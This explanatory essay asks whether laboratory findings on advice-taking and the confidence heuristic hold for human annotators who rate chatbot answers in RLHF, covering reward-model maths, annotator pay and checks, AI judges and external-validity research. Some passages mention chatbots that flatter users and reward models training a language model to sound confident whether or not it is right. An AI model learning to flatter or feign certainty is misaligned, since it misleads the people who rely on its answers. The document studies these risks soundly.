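# Do findings from judgment and decision research hold for people who rate AI outputs?

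## What annotators do and what the experiments measure

In preference annotation, people called annotators compare or score a language model's answers so that a developer can train or evaluate the model on their judgments. Developers rely on annotators in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and say which they think is better.

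Psychologists have spent decades studying mistakes that look like the ones annotators make. In laboratory studies, people tend to assume that a confident speaker is right, and they find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Researchers who work on language models often cite such findings to predict what annotators will get wrong. How well those predictions hold depends partly on how similar annotation is to the experiments. A participant in an advice experiment answers a question, sees some advice and may lose a bonus by using it badly. An annotator may spend the week grading hundreds of answers to other people's questions.

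### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes, "I forgot my blood-pressure tablet this morning. Should I take two tonight?" The language model produces two answers. Answer A warns against doubling the dose and suggests asking a pharmacist about the missed tablet. Answer B, which is bad advice, says in a warm and certain tone that two tablets tonight will make up for it.

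An annotator sees the prompt, both answers and a scale. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes the usual scales. One has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points and no tie, so annotators had to favor one answer. Some projects have the annotator rate each answer separately from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on the comparison, and they usually keep only which answer won. Lambert points out that both answers can be wrong, so the winner may be too.

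Annotators also work from written instructions. In 2022, OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Buyers of annotation rarely show such documents to outsiders.

The developer then fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and picks is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A the logistic function of the difference in scores:

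$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that the annotator picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. If the annotator picked A, the fitting procedure widens the gap a little. If she picked B, it narrows the gap, and the adjustment is about 2.7 times as large because the model had assigned that choice a probability of only 0.27.

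In the last step, the language model writes answers to many new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. With either method, the annotator's choice in the tablets example affects the answers the model later gives other people.

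The formula also helps separate two kinds of error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If careful annotators would pick A 73% of the time and she chooses at random on one comparison in five, she picks A about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.5). The fitted difference in scores then falls from 1 to about 0.78, so the reward model still ranks A above B, but by a smaller margin. More data can make up for much of this.

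A bias that annotators share is worse than random noise. If annotators who face two equally good answers choose the more confident one 62% of the time, the reward model will give confidence a bonus of about half a point. Later training will then make the language model sound more confident, whether or not its answers are right. More comparisons of the same kind only make the estimate of that bonus more precise. Most of the psychological effects that researchers cite would push annotators' choices in a particular direction as well as add noise.

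### Who the annotators are

According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Developers buy the work from vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit contractors. In his example of a smaller contract, a developer pays about $500,000 for weekly batches over six weeks and expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

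Many of these contractors are highly educated. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) includes a survey of 914 US annotators on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Of these, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. Scale AI has an interest in the findings, since it supplied some of the report's data and hosts the report on its site. Crowd workers, who pick up small tasks on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, are changing too. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, experts make up 30% of Prolific's participants.

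Ordinary users also annotate. OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two responses to a question and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users know best what they wanted from their own prompts but have no duty or incentive to judge carefully.

Estimates of pay vary widely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median of $15 an hour among 160 US data workers surveyed between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. They included search raters and content moderators as well as people who judge chatbot answers, so they are not a random sample of annotators. Mercor's own figure, in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, is an average of $105 an hour, with $50 for generalists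 who review and annotate output. Mercor recruits many specialists, and an advertised rate leaves out unpaid time. Workers on Outlier told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that the platform mostly did not pay for training and meetings, and two of them put their real rate at around $4 or $5 an hour. There is probably no typical wage, as the human feedback used to train one model may come from both a lawyer earning $400 an hour and a rater earning $14.

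Time limits matter as much as the hourly rate. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. One former Outlier worker described getting five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At that pace, the survey's median week of 29 paid hours would include about 350 tasks. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Under those terms, an annotator who takes extra time to check a claim about a drug dose can lose pay.

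### How companies check the work

A company that buys labels for photographs can mix in gold questions, which are items with a known answer, and count the errors. It can do the same for some comparisons of chatbot answers, when one of the two answers contains a clear mistake. But Liu and colleagues stress that most comparisons have no true label, because two careful people may want different things from an answer. They describe expert review as the industry's main tool, and propose instead checking whether an annotator gives the same judgment when shown the same comparison again. A company can use either kind of check to set pay, through a fixed bonus for passing or a rate that rises with measured quality.

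Gold questions and repeats don't work with users, because the platform does not choose what they ask. Cai and Li instead generate one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's response more than half the time, and the developer can drop the labels of users who don't.

These last two checks are good at catching people who click at random, but much worse at catching bias. An annotator who always picks the confident answer agrees with herself perfectly. A user who always picks the longer response will pass Cai and Li's test if the stronger model writes longer responses.

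Annotators can find the checks on their work hard to understand. Only 14% of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Almost a third had been suspended, mostly without pay, and some said they never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. Annotators do face consequences, but these depend on a reviewer's verdict rather than on what happens to the person who takes the tablets. An annotator may therefore do better by guessing which answer the reviewer would pick than by working out which is true.

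### How much of the work AI judges do

Developers can also ask a language model which of two answers is better. In the 2026 course slides *Lecture 7*, Lambert says this kind of AI feedback "became the default" after early doubts, and estimates that it costs less than one cent per prompt, compared with $1 to $10 or more for a human preference. Published datasets show this shift. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a large language model, with no human annotators at this step, to score every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses both human annotators and AI judges, and gives them nearly the same guideline.

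The exact balance between human raters and AI judges in the leading commercial models is not publicly known, according to Lambert. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert adds that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic work finds that synthetic preferences perform comparably. Human and AI judgments are also not always separate. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint, for *Job seekers find a new source of income*, that the company has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

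Human judgment therefore still matters, though probably for a shrinking share of comparisons. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that AI judges' preferences differ substantially from people's, in ways that vary with the data. Lambert relays a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels have little noise but more bias. If the psychological findings carry over to annotators, this rule understates the bias in human labels.

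### What the laboratory experiments measure

Much of the relevant psychology comes from two experimental designs. One is the judge–advisor experiment, in which a participant estimates a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then sees another person's estimate and may revise her own. The main measure is the weight of advice, which is how far she moves toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and her first estimate. Someone who first says 1800, sees 1900 and settles on 1830 has a weight of 0.3. People commonly move less than the quality of the advice warrants.

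In an attitude-change experiment, participants read or hear a message that argues for a position, for instance that a university should introduce a new final exam. The experimenter varies a feature such as the strength of the arguments or the expertise of the speaker between groups. Participants then rate how much they agree with the position, and the experimenter compares the groups' ratings.

The table describes common versions of each setting; single studies and projects differ.

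| | Judge–advisor experiment | Attitude-change experiment | Preference annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes of one judgment | Small, often part of a bonus | Usually none | Very small, unless the item is a check |
| Response form | A number, then a revised number | Agreement on a scale | A choice between two answers, or a score for each |
| Own answer first? | Yes, the design requires it | Often a prior attitude, which the experimenter may measure | Often not |
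| Repetitions | Often a dozen or more in one session | One message or a few | Up to hundreds a week for contractors; occasional for users |
| Pay | Flat fee or course credit, often with performance pay | Flat fee or course credit | By the hour or task, sometimes with a bonus; nothing for users |
| Consequences of a wrong judgment | A smaller bonus | None; often there is no right answer | None from the error itself, but a failed check can cost a contractor work |
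| Feedback on accuracy | Usually none during the task | None | Sparse, and often without reasons |
| Receives the message or grades it? | Receives advice and may use it | Receives a message and may come to agree | Grades two messages, usually to someone else |

The tablets example illustrates the last row, which is the easiest to overlook. The patient was thinking of taking two, reads that she shouldn't, and has to decide what to do tonight. A psychologist could measure how much the answer changed her mind, and she would suffer the consequences if it misled her. The annotator, who has no tablets and no plan to change, only says which of the two answers is better. She may pick A because she is following instructions to favour caution, without being sure that A is right, or pick B because it is friendlier, without forming a view on doubling a dose.

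This difference in task changes what a laboratory result can predict. Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, so nobody can calculate it for an annotator who picks an answer without making a first estimate. She also compares two messages, so an effect can show up in the data only if it favours one over the other. If fluent writing makes people trust whatever they read more, it may raise her trust in A and B equally and leave her choice unchanged.

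The annotator may be easier or harder to fool than the patient. The annotator has instructions to look for errors, and some projects let her search the web. But the patient knows her own prescription and has a strong reason to call the pharmacist, while the annotator has a few minutes and another task waiting.

Some annotators do both jobs. A ChatGPT user who chooses between two responses asked the question herself and may act on the one she picks, so she is much closer to the patient. A contractor who writes her own prompts is somewhere in between, since she may already have an opinion that one of the answers supports. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers to it, and he traces the question to the RLHF researcher John Schulman.

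## When a laboratory finding holds elsewhere

Suppose a psychologist asks 200 students to guess the years of some historical events and then shows each of them a stranger's advice. Half the students see advice from a stranger who sounds certain, and the rest see the same advice from one who sounds hesitant. The first group moves its guesses further toward the advice. Psychologists call this reliance on a speaker's confidence the confidence heuristic. A developer who reads the study may conclude that annotators will favour Answer B in the tablets example because it sounds more certain.

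The developer may be right, but the experiment alone can't show that. External validity is the extent to which an effect found in one study holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. No study has external validity for every purpose. This one might be a good guide to how patients respond to a confident pharmacist but a poor guide to how contractors grade chatbots. Anyone generalising from it therefore has to say first what they are generalising to.

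### Four differences between a study and its target

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment by comparing two outcomes for the same person: what she would do with the treatment and what she would do without it. Nobody can observe both. But if the psychologist assigns students to the two groups at random, the difference between the groups' averages estimates the average effect for those students:

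$$E_{P}\left[\,Y(T=1,\ c) - Y(T=0,\ c)\,\right]$$

Here $P$ is the group of people in the study, $T$ is the treatment (1 for certain advice, 0 for hesitant advice), $Y$ is the outcome and $c$ is the setting. The developer wants to know something else:

$$E_{P^*}\left[\,Y^*(T^*=1,\ c^*) - Y^*(T^*=0,\ c^*)\,\right]$$

The developer's case differs from the experiment in four ways. The people are now contractors, the treatment is a certain tone in a written answer, the outcome is which of two answers the contractor picks, and the setting is a paid shift with a time limit. A framework from political science attaches one assumption to each difference, and all four must hold for the developer to apply the experiment's effect size to the contractors.

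- **People.** Once the researcher has accounted for the traits she measured, people who took part must respond to the treatment in the same way as people who didn't. An unmeasured trait breaks this assumption if it affects both who takes part and how strongly the treatment works.
- **Treatment.** The version in the experiment must have the same average effect as the version in the target. A stranger who says "I'm sure it was 1870" and a chatbot that writes without hedging would have to be equally persuasive.
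- **Outcome.** The effect on what the experimenter measured must equal the effect on what the developer cares about. Here that can't be literally true, because weight of advice is a share of a distance and a pick is one of two answers.
- **Setting.** The setting may change the effect only through features that the researcher has measured, such as the time limit or the bonus. Random assignment inside one setting does nothing to make this true.

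What varied within a study determines whether a difference counts as one of people or of setting. If some students had two minutes and others had ten, the researcher can see how time changes the effect and adjust for a platform where most tasks are rushed. She can't do this if every student had ten minutes, because she has no data on rushed judgments. The same problem arises if pay or the consequences of a mistake were the same for every participant.

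Researchers can sometimes correct for differences between their participants and the people of interest after an experiment. They can rarely correct for differences in treatments and outcomes, so they have to design the study with treatments and outcomes close to the real ones. For preference annotation, that means showing participants chatbot answers and recording which ones they pick or how they score them.

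### Adjusting for different people

An invented example shows how the correction for differences in people works. Suppose a certain tone makes inattentive people 10 percentage points more likely to pick an answer, and attentive people only 2 points more likely. In a sample that is 80% inattentive, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 points. If only 30% of the developer's annotators are inattentive, the predicted average effect across all the annotators is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2, or 4.4 points.

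This calculation assumes that annotators respond like equally attentive students, and that the two groups don't differ in some other trait that changes the effect, such as knowledge of medicine. The developer needs a measure of attention that works the same way in both groups, and needs to know what share of her annotators are inattentive. The calculation doesn't adjust for differences in treatment, outcome or setting.

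Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a study of 200 students with this mix, only 40 are attentive, and those 40 have to represent 70% of the target group. The adjusted estimate is about as precise as one from 78 people drawn from the target group itself. Researchers can instead model how the effect varies with people's traits and use that to predict the effect in the new group. A third kind of method combines the two and gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct. None of these methods can recover the effect for attentive people if the study included none.

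In this example the effect shrinks but keeps its direction. Now suppose the attentive people have instructions to mark down unsupported claims, so a certain tone makes them 2 points less likely to pick an answer. The overall effect is then 7.6 points in a group that is 80% inattentive, 1.6 points in one that is 30% inattentive, and −0.8 points in one that is 10% inattentive. The direction reverses once fewer than one person in six is inattentive, which could happen in a carefully trained expert workforce.

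### Predicting the direction without the size

Effect generalisation is the claim that an effect has a predictable size elsewhere. A developer needs it to estimate how many points of bias to expect. Sign generalisation is the weaker claim that the effect has the same direction elsewhere, whatever its size. It is easier to defend, and it is enough for a developer who only wants to know which way annotators lean.

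Even the claim that an effect has the same direction in a new setting is hard to defend. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, show mathematically that comparing the signs of two studies tests external validity only if the studies make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. Otherwise, a difference in sign could come from either the new setting or the new design. They add that running more studies reduces random error but can make the problem of mismatched designs worse. So if a researcher finds no confidence effect in annotators' picks, that doesn't show that annotators are immune to the effect in the advice experiments, because both the people and the measure have changed.

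One practical response is to build variety into a single study, for example by running the same comparison task with unpaid students, crowd workers and expert contractors. If raters in all three groups favor a certain tone, that supports the prediction that a fourth group will too, provided the effect in that group lies between the smallest and largest effects the researcher found. She can make this assumption more plausible by deliberately choosing extreme groups, such as students who skim and experts who have time to search the web. The prediction fails if the fourth group is more extreme than any she tested.

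Researchers can use a simple test when results are mostly, but not entirely, consistent across groups. Suppose the p-values for a positive effect in three groups are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. A researcher can claim a positive effect in all three groups only if every p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so she can't claim that here. To claim a positive effect in at least two of the three, she doubles the second-smallest p-value to correct for having several chances to succeed. The result is 0.04, which is below the threshold, so she can make this weaker claim.

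### Why a small shared lean matters

Direction is particularly useful in preference annotation because a reward model can learn a small lean very reliably. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, annotators pick the more confident one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, confidence then earns a bonus of

$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

in log-odds, the units of the reward score. With 100 independent comparisons, the random error in the 55% is about 5 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish the lean from chance. With 10,000 comparisons the random error is

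$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005$$

or half a percentage point. The lean is still 5 points, ten times the random error.

Real comparisons aren't fully independent, because each annotator makes many of them. If 100 annotators each make 100 comparisons, and picks by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, the random error rises to about 1.2 points. That is still much smaller than the lean, which only annotators who lean the other way would cancel out.

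Training would reward the language model for sounding more confident whether raters preferred the more confident answer 52% or 60% of the time, although the bonus would be 0.08 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. A developer who can trust the direction of a laboratory effect knows what to look for, and can then measure its size in her own data, which have the right people, treatment, outcome and setting.

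The size of an effect also matters when confidence competes with accuracy. If annotators would normally pick a correct answer over an incorrect one 73% of the time, the gap in scores is 1. If the incorrect answer gets a bonus of 0.20 for sounding confident, the gap narrows to 0.8, and annotators still pick the correct answer 69% of the time. A bonus of this size would therefore mostly change the outcome of close comparisons. But a language model can probably learn to sound more certain in every answer more easily than it can learn to be right more often, so even a small bonus may visibly affect its style.

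### Naming the cause correctly

All of this assumes that confidence caused the laboratory effect. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, use an invented experiment to show how a researcher can be wrong about what caused an effect. A laboratory sends postcards to people summoned for jury service in Riverside County, California. Half receive a standard reminder and half a card that warns of fines or prison. The warning raises turnout by 10%, and the laboratory reports that enforcement messages cause jurors to turn up.

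Because the laboratory assigned the cards at random, it can be fairly sure that something about the second card worked. But besides the threat, the second card had more text, including a statute number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the extra text. The outcome may also be mislabeled. If the court's clerk records people with a valid excuse as having fulfilled their duty, the card may have led more people to submit excuses rather than to serve.

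Construct validity is how well researchers' names for a cause and an outcome match the real cause and outcome. Esterling and colleagues call the parts of a treatment that cause its effect active ingredients, and the other parts inert. In their story, the laboratory next sends the same cards in Orange County, which is richer, and finds no effect. It concludes that affluence suppresses the effect of the threat. That may be right, but the laboratory never established that the threat caused the effect in Riverside, so it can hardly explain why the threat stopped working.

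Confidence in chatbot answers raises the same difficulty. Answer B in the tablets example sounds certain, but it is also warm and tells the patient she can do what she was already considering. An annotator might prefer it for any of these reasons. In an advice experiment, by contrast, confidence may be a number, such as an advisor's report of being 90% sure. A researcher could test certainty more directly by rewriting one answer to hedge less while keeping the same facts, length and warmth. Even then, the rewritten answer might also sound more expert or be easier to read.

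Esterling and colleagues argue that without assumptions about construct and external validity, an experimenter can say only that whatever she did, at one time and place, affected whatever she measured. They therefore reject the common view that internal validity (whether the treatment caused the difference in the study) comes before the other kinds. Their argument is strongest for people who use results from other people's experiments. A developer usually takes only the conclusion from an advice experiment, such as "people trust confident speakers". If the cause was something other than confidence, that conclusion is useless to the developer even if the experiment was run perfectly.

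### Experiments that nobody meant to generalise

Some psychologists would say that the developer expects the wrong thing from laboratory experiments. In 1983 Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault experiments for failing at something the experimenters never attempted. An experimenter may want to test whether a theory correctly predicts what people do in the laboratory, or to show that something *can* happen, even if it rarely does. If students in an experiment came to believe a false statement because they had read it twice, the experiment would show that repetition alone can increase belief, but not how often that happens to people who read the news.

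Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) make a similar case for consumer research in *Beyond External Validity*, arguing that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

Mook's argument justifies the psychologist's experiment, but not the developer's use of its result to predict what annotators will do. Her prediction is a claim about the world outside the laboratory, and she needs evidence for it. The argument does suggest that she should use the theory behind the result rather than the average effect. Suppose the best explanation of the confidence heuristic is that people rely on confidence when they have little other information. Then annotators who can look up the advice on missed tablets should rely less on tone than annotators who can't. She couldn't predict this from an average effect among students. If a test with annotators confirmed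 it, she would have a reason to give them more time or a search tool.

*External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), which draws on research into aggression, argues that whether a laboratory result carries over depends on the meaning participants give to the setting and to their own actions, rather than on how closely the laboratory resembles everyday life. A researcher could copy an annotation platform exactly and still get a different result if student participants treat the task as a puzzle and contractors treat it as a test they must pass to keep their jobs. The article also stresses that whether a result generalises is an empirical question, and psychologists have some data on it.

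### How often laboratory and field results agree

In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (1999), Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman compared laboratory studies with field studies, which take place in workplaces, schools and other everyday settings. They used meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on one topic, and found 38 pairs of average effects, one from the laboratory and one from the field. The topics included aggression, helping, leadership and memory. The two sets of effects agreed well, with a correlation of 0.73, and the researchers concluded that psychological laboratories had generally produced true and nontrivial findings.

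Other researchers then cited that conclusion to argue that their own findings would generalise. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, tested whether this reliance was justified, using 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same as the earlier one, at 0.71 after he removed one possible outlier, but it varied widely by subfield and by the size of the laboratory effect.

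| Laboratory effects in Mitchell's data | Pairs | Laboratory–field correlation | Share that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Large effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |
| Medium effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Small effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |

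Findings from industrial–organisational psychology, the study of behaviour at work, carried over so well that they raised the overall correlation, which falls to 0.55 without them. Findings from social psychology carried over less well, partly because its researchers study so many small effects, which carried over less reliably in both fields.

Even a high correlation between laboratory and field effects is weak support for predicting the size of a field effect. It shows that larger laboratory effects tend to go with larger field effects, which could be true even if every field effect were half as big as its laboratory counterpart. In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects both averaged 0.17, measured as correlations. The average difference between them was only 0.01, but its standard deviation was 0.18, so the gap for a particular topic was often about as large as the effect itself.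 These gaps cancelled out only across topics. For social psychology, Mitchell's fitted line predicts a field effect of about 0.30 from a laboratory effect of 0.40, with a lot of scatter.

One of the 38 pairs from 1999 is relevant to chatbots that flatter their users. In 54 laboratory samples from university studies, ingratiation, which includes flattery, improved people's evaluations of the person doing it by 0.38 standard deviations. In field studies it made them slightly worse, by 0.07. A prediction based on the laboratory results would have got even the direction of the field result wrong, though this doesn't show that annotators resist flattery.

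The share of effects that change sign is hard to interpret exactly. Some small effects must have changed sign by chance, since their averages were close to zero, and this makes laboratory findings look less reliable than they are. On the other hand, researchers tend to write meta-analyses about topics where earlier studies succeeded, so the pairs probably leave out many weak findings. Field studies also have flaws, and some of Mitchell's comparisons were between less and more realistic conditions rather than between a laboratory and the field.

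Comparing experiments in pairs avoids some of these problems. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed recent social science experiments that researchers had run in parallel in the laboratory and the field. They found a correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field rankings of the effects, but warned that this figure may be distorted because researchers had constructed the comparisons ad hoc.

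It's unclear which row of the table fits annotators best. The effects researchers cite about them, such as the confidence heuristic, mostly come from social psychology, where about a quarter of laboratory effects changed sign in the field. Annotation is also paid work, and laboratory findings about work held up best. But Mitchell found that laboratory studies of performance evaluations predicted field results less well than other laboratory studies of work, and evaluating performance is probably the topic in work research most like grading answers.

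A reasonable first guess is therefore that a small effect from social psychology has a one-in-four chance of reversing outside the laboratory, and that a large one has a much lower chance. Both guesses may be too low, because Mitchell's pairs measured roughly the same outcome in and outside the laboratory, whereas a prediction about annotators often involves a different outcome as well as a different setting.

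### Advice research in the laboratory and in organisations

The weight-of-advice experiments described earlier belong to a literature with almost no such pairs. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) examined 143 studies from management and psychology journals, published between 2006 and 2020. It sorted the studies by topic, method and the authors' departments, and found two separate literatures. One had 121 studies, mostly laboratory experiments, and the other had 22, all field studies of organisations.

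Laboratory and field researchers measure different things when they study advice. A typical laboratory study is a judge–advisor experiment with students or other laypeople. Participants receive unrequested advice from an anonymous stranger and decide within minutes, and the researcher measures how much they use the advice. In a typical field study, managers recall whom they consulted about a product or a strategy, and the researcher relates their answers to an outcome such as the firm's growth. The managers usually know the advisor, and the decision may take months. Field researchers mainly learn when and why people ask for advice.

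Where their findings overlap, both groups of researchers agree that people are more likely to seek or use advice when they are unsure of themselves, the task is hard, or the advisor is an expert they trust. Kämmer and colleagues also conclude that advice generally helps. In estimation experiments, a single piece of advice reduces error by about 20%. In the field, firms whose chief executives reported seeking more strategic advice had higher returns, though chief executives of well-run firms may simply ask for more advice. A field experiment in India provides more convincing evidence. Start-ups grew faster and failed less often when their founders received advice from peers who encouraged regular meetings, consistent goals and frequent feedback to employees.

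Some evidence also suggests that the direction of a specific effect carries over. Laboratory participants whom an experimenter had given more power over others tended to use advice less. Outside the laboratory, professionals who described themselves as powerful were less likely to take advice from their coworkers, according to other people's ratings. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared because the laboratory work measured weight of advice, while the workplace ratings measured how well someone listens.

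For predictions about annotators, the main gap in the field evidence is how much people use advice. Laboratory participants move on average about a third of the way toward someone else's estimate. Researchers call this egocentric discounting when participants give their own estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants. Field researchers have found the use of advice difficult to measure, and often assume that managers use the advice they sought. They have hardly tested egocentric discounting, so the agreement between the laboratory and field literatures offers almost no support for it outside the laboratory, and doesn't count against it either.

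Three teams published commentaries on the review, all about method. *The Methodology and Theory of Future Research on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) summarises and answers them. Blunden and Rader objected that researchers measure the objective effects of advice and neglect what the people involved think happened. For example, an advisor and the person she advised may disagree about whether he used her advice.

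Dalal and Baines objected that laboratory researchers rely too heavily on the weight of advice and similar formulas. The weight of advice can be high even when a participant barely changes her estimate. If she first says 100, sees advice of 102 and settles on 103, it is 1.5. Dalal and Baines would replace it with polynomial regression, which keeps the first estimate and the advice separate and can fit a curved relationship between them and the final answer. This method still needs a first estimate, which many annotators never make.

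The third team, Van Swol and colleagues, suggested using software to analyse the language of many real advice conversations, and also studying advice from chatbots. Both proposals would bring the research closer to preference annotation, since the advice would be text rather than a number. Kämmer and colleagues welcomed all three teams' suggestions. They added that advice research lacks broad theories, and that until it has them, researchers should check whether existing findings hold in different kinds of experiment.

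Egocentric discounting is well established when people estimate quantities, but in their review, Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence for it when people choose between options. In several experiments with two options, participants often adopted the advice. When participants forecast whether a hypothetical share price would rise or fall, they relied on advisors more than the advisors' track records justified. In numerical tasks, people who made no estimate of their own before seeing the advice stayed closer to it than people who did. An annotator who picks between two answers without first forming a view is more like these participants than those who discount advice.

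## Laboratory experiments on taking advice

Suppose a participant in a judge–advisor experiment first guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, sees an advisor's estimate of 200 and settles on 137. Her weight of advice (WOA) is

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}} = \frac{137 - 100}{200 - 100} = 0.37$$

A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it whole.

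To say that 0.37 is too low, a researcher has to know which weight would have been best. If the two people's errors are independent, and neither person tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the typical size of the participant's errors and $\sigma_A$ that of the advisor's. With an equally good advisor, the best weight is 0.5, which is a plain average. It rises to 0.8 if the advisor's errors are half as large as the participant's, and falls to 0.2 if they are twice as large. So 0.37 is too little weight for an equal and too much for someone far worse. Jaquiery, in *Context of advice*, a review of these experiments, points out that many researchers don't calculate the best weight or report enough detail for anyone else to do so.

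### How much weight people give to advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 average weights from 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants. The overall average was 0.39, meaning that participants moved 39% of the way from their first estimate toward the advice. The weight depended most on what participants knew about the advisor. They moved 48% of the way when the advisor's description suggested good advice (an expert, for example), 37% when it was neutral ("another participant"), and 32% when it suggested poor advice (a novice).

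People clearly give more weight to advice from experts than to advice from neutral advisors. It is less certain that they give more weight to neutral advisors than to poor ones. That difference was statistically significant in the main model (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues treat the two weights as equal in their interpretation. They suggest that people treat an unknown advisor almost like a bad one because they worry more about getting bad advice than about missing good advice.

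Bailey and colleagues also argue that 48% is close to the rational 50%, so people may discount advice less often than researchers thought. But 50% is the right weight only when the adviser is as accurate as the participant. If participants believed that the expert's errors were half the size of their own, they should have moved 80% of the way to the expert's estimate.

Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture didn't predict how much weight they gave advice, although few studies included children or people over 65. Whether participants had asked for the advice and how many advisors they had didn't matter either, but few studies varied these. Participants who earned money for accuracy used advice differently, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the type of advisor and task. When the advisor was neutral, people moved 35% of the way toward the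 advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasting sales or rating a service. This gap matters for annotation because many comparisons have no definite answer.

It's harder to tell whether people respond to how good the advice is. When Bailey and colleagues looked at accuracy alone, they found that people gave accurate advice more weight. But they could determine accuracy for only 35% of the averages, so they left it out of the main model.

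These averages are probably somewhat too high. The pattern of results suggests that some studies with low weights went unpublished. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero when a participant moves away from the advice, which removes the negative values. The averages also vary a great deal between experiments, and almost none of that variation is sampling error. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report suggest that the true average in a new experiment would probably fall between about 0.07 and 0.71. A developer could predict from this that people in a new setting will move toward advice, but not how far.

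### What the average hides

Many people keep their first estimate exactly and some copy the advice, so an average weight of 0.37 doesn't mean that most people move 37% of the way. In three datasets that Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed, the weights had three peaks, which he modelled as the result of two stages. In the first, which takes little effort, a person decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. If she chooses to compromise, she then decides how far to move, which is harder. Statisticians call this a dual-hurdle model.

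*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented in 2026, applied such a model to over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. People most often compromised, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But responses varied widely across both studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

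The difference affects how much people gain from advice. Suppose participants and advisors are equally accurate. If every participant moves 37% of the way toward the advice, the average squared error falls by 47%, since 0.63² + 0.37² is about 0.53. Weighting both estimates equally would reduce it by 50%, so participants lose very little accuracy by discounting advice this way. If instead 37% of participants adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it, the average weight on advice is still 0.37, but the error doesn't fall, because each participant ends up with one person's estimate instead of a blend of two.

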